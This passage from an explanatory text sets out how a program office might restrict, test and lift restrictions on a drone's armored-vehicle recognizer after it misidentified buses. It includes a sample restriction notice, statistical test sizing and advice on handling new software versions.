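- Equipment that the recognizer depends on can fail without the crew noticing.

Two mistakes in 40 would therefore require a larger sample but no restriction. If staff checked 40 trucks every week, chance alone would trigger the third criterion about twice a year. That is acceptable if the restriction is minor, such as adding a second sensor by day.

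A restriction should cover only as much as the evidence requires. In 1991 the right response was to restart the Patriots, not to switch them off until the new software arrived. Any commander should be able to restrict use in the command's own units, and the program office should be able to do so for everyone. For the bus, its message might read:

> **Armored-vehicle recognizer, version 2.1: interim restriction from 1200 Zulu, 14 January**  
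> Two brigades report that during the day the recognizer declared buses to be armored vehicles. Nobody attacked the buses.  
> Operators must confirm every daytime declaration with a second sensor that does not use the recognizer. If they cannot, they must identify the target by other means. All other limits on the card still apply.  
> Operators must save the image and settings for every rejected declaration.  
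> Each unit must acknowledge this notice by 1800 Zulu. The program office will call any unit that does not. A unit that receives the notice late must apply it at once.  
> The program office will review this restriction on 28 January. It stays in force until the office lifts it in writing.

Lifting the restriction should take more evidence than imposing it. Engineers should first reproduce the mistake, and testers should then measure the false declaration rate for buses. The program office should lift it only after the test agency agrees and every unit has the new card.

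Testers also have to decide how many mistakes to allow. To show with 95% confidence that the misidentification rate is below 2%, they would need to test 149 buses with no mistakes, but a recognizer with a true rate of 2% would fail that test 95% of the time. They could instead test 600 buses and require the upper end of the interval to stay below 4%, which allows up to 14 mistakes. A recognizer with a true rate of 2% would pass that test about three times in four. If nobody can arrange that many independent trials, the restriction should become a permanent line on the card.

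### When a new version replaces the old one

If developers retrain the recognizer on the saved images and release version 2.2, the new version may no longer mistake buses for tanks, but it may be worse at telling trucks from tanks. The old error may therefore be out of date, and the old card is too.

Frequent releases make field data much less useful. If developers release a version every week and staff assess 40 trucks a week, each version's field error rate will be based on only 40 trucks. Staff can't simply combine the weekly results, because each week's mistakes came from a different model. They could keep an archive of labeled images and run every new version on all of it.

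That archive has to include randomly chosen images as well as known mistakes. Version 2.1 got every image saved as one of its mistakes wrong, so almost any other version would do better on those images, even one that was worse overall. Developers should separate training and test images by place and date, or the same bus could appear in both.

Drones will not all change versions on the same day. Some may run version 2.1 for weeks after version 2.2 is ready. The program office should keep the bus restriction on version 2.1 until every unit confirms that it has stopped using that version.
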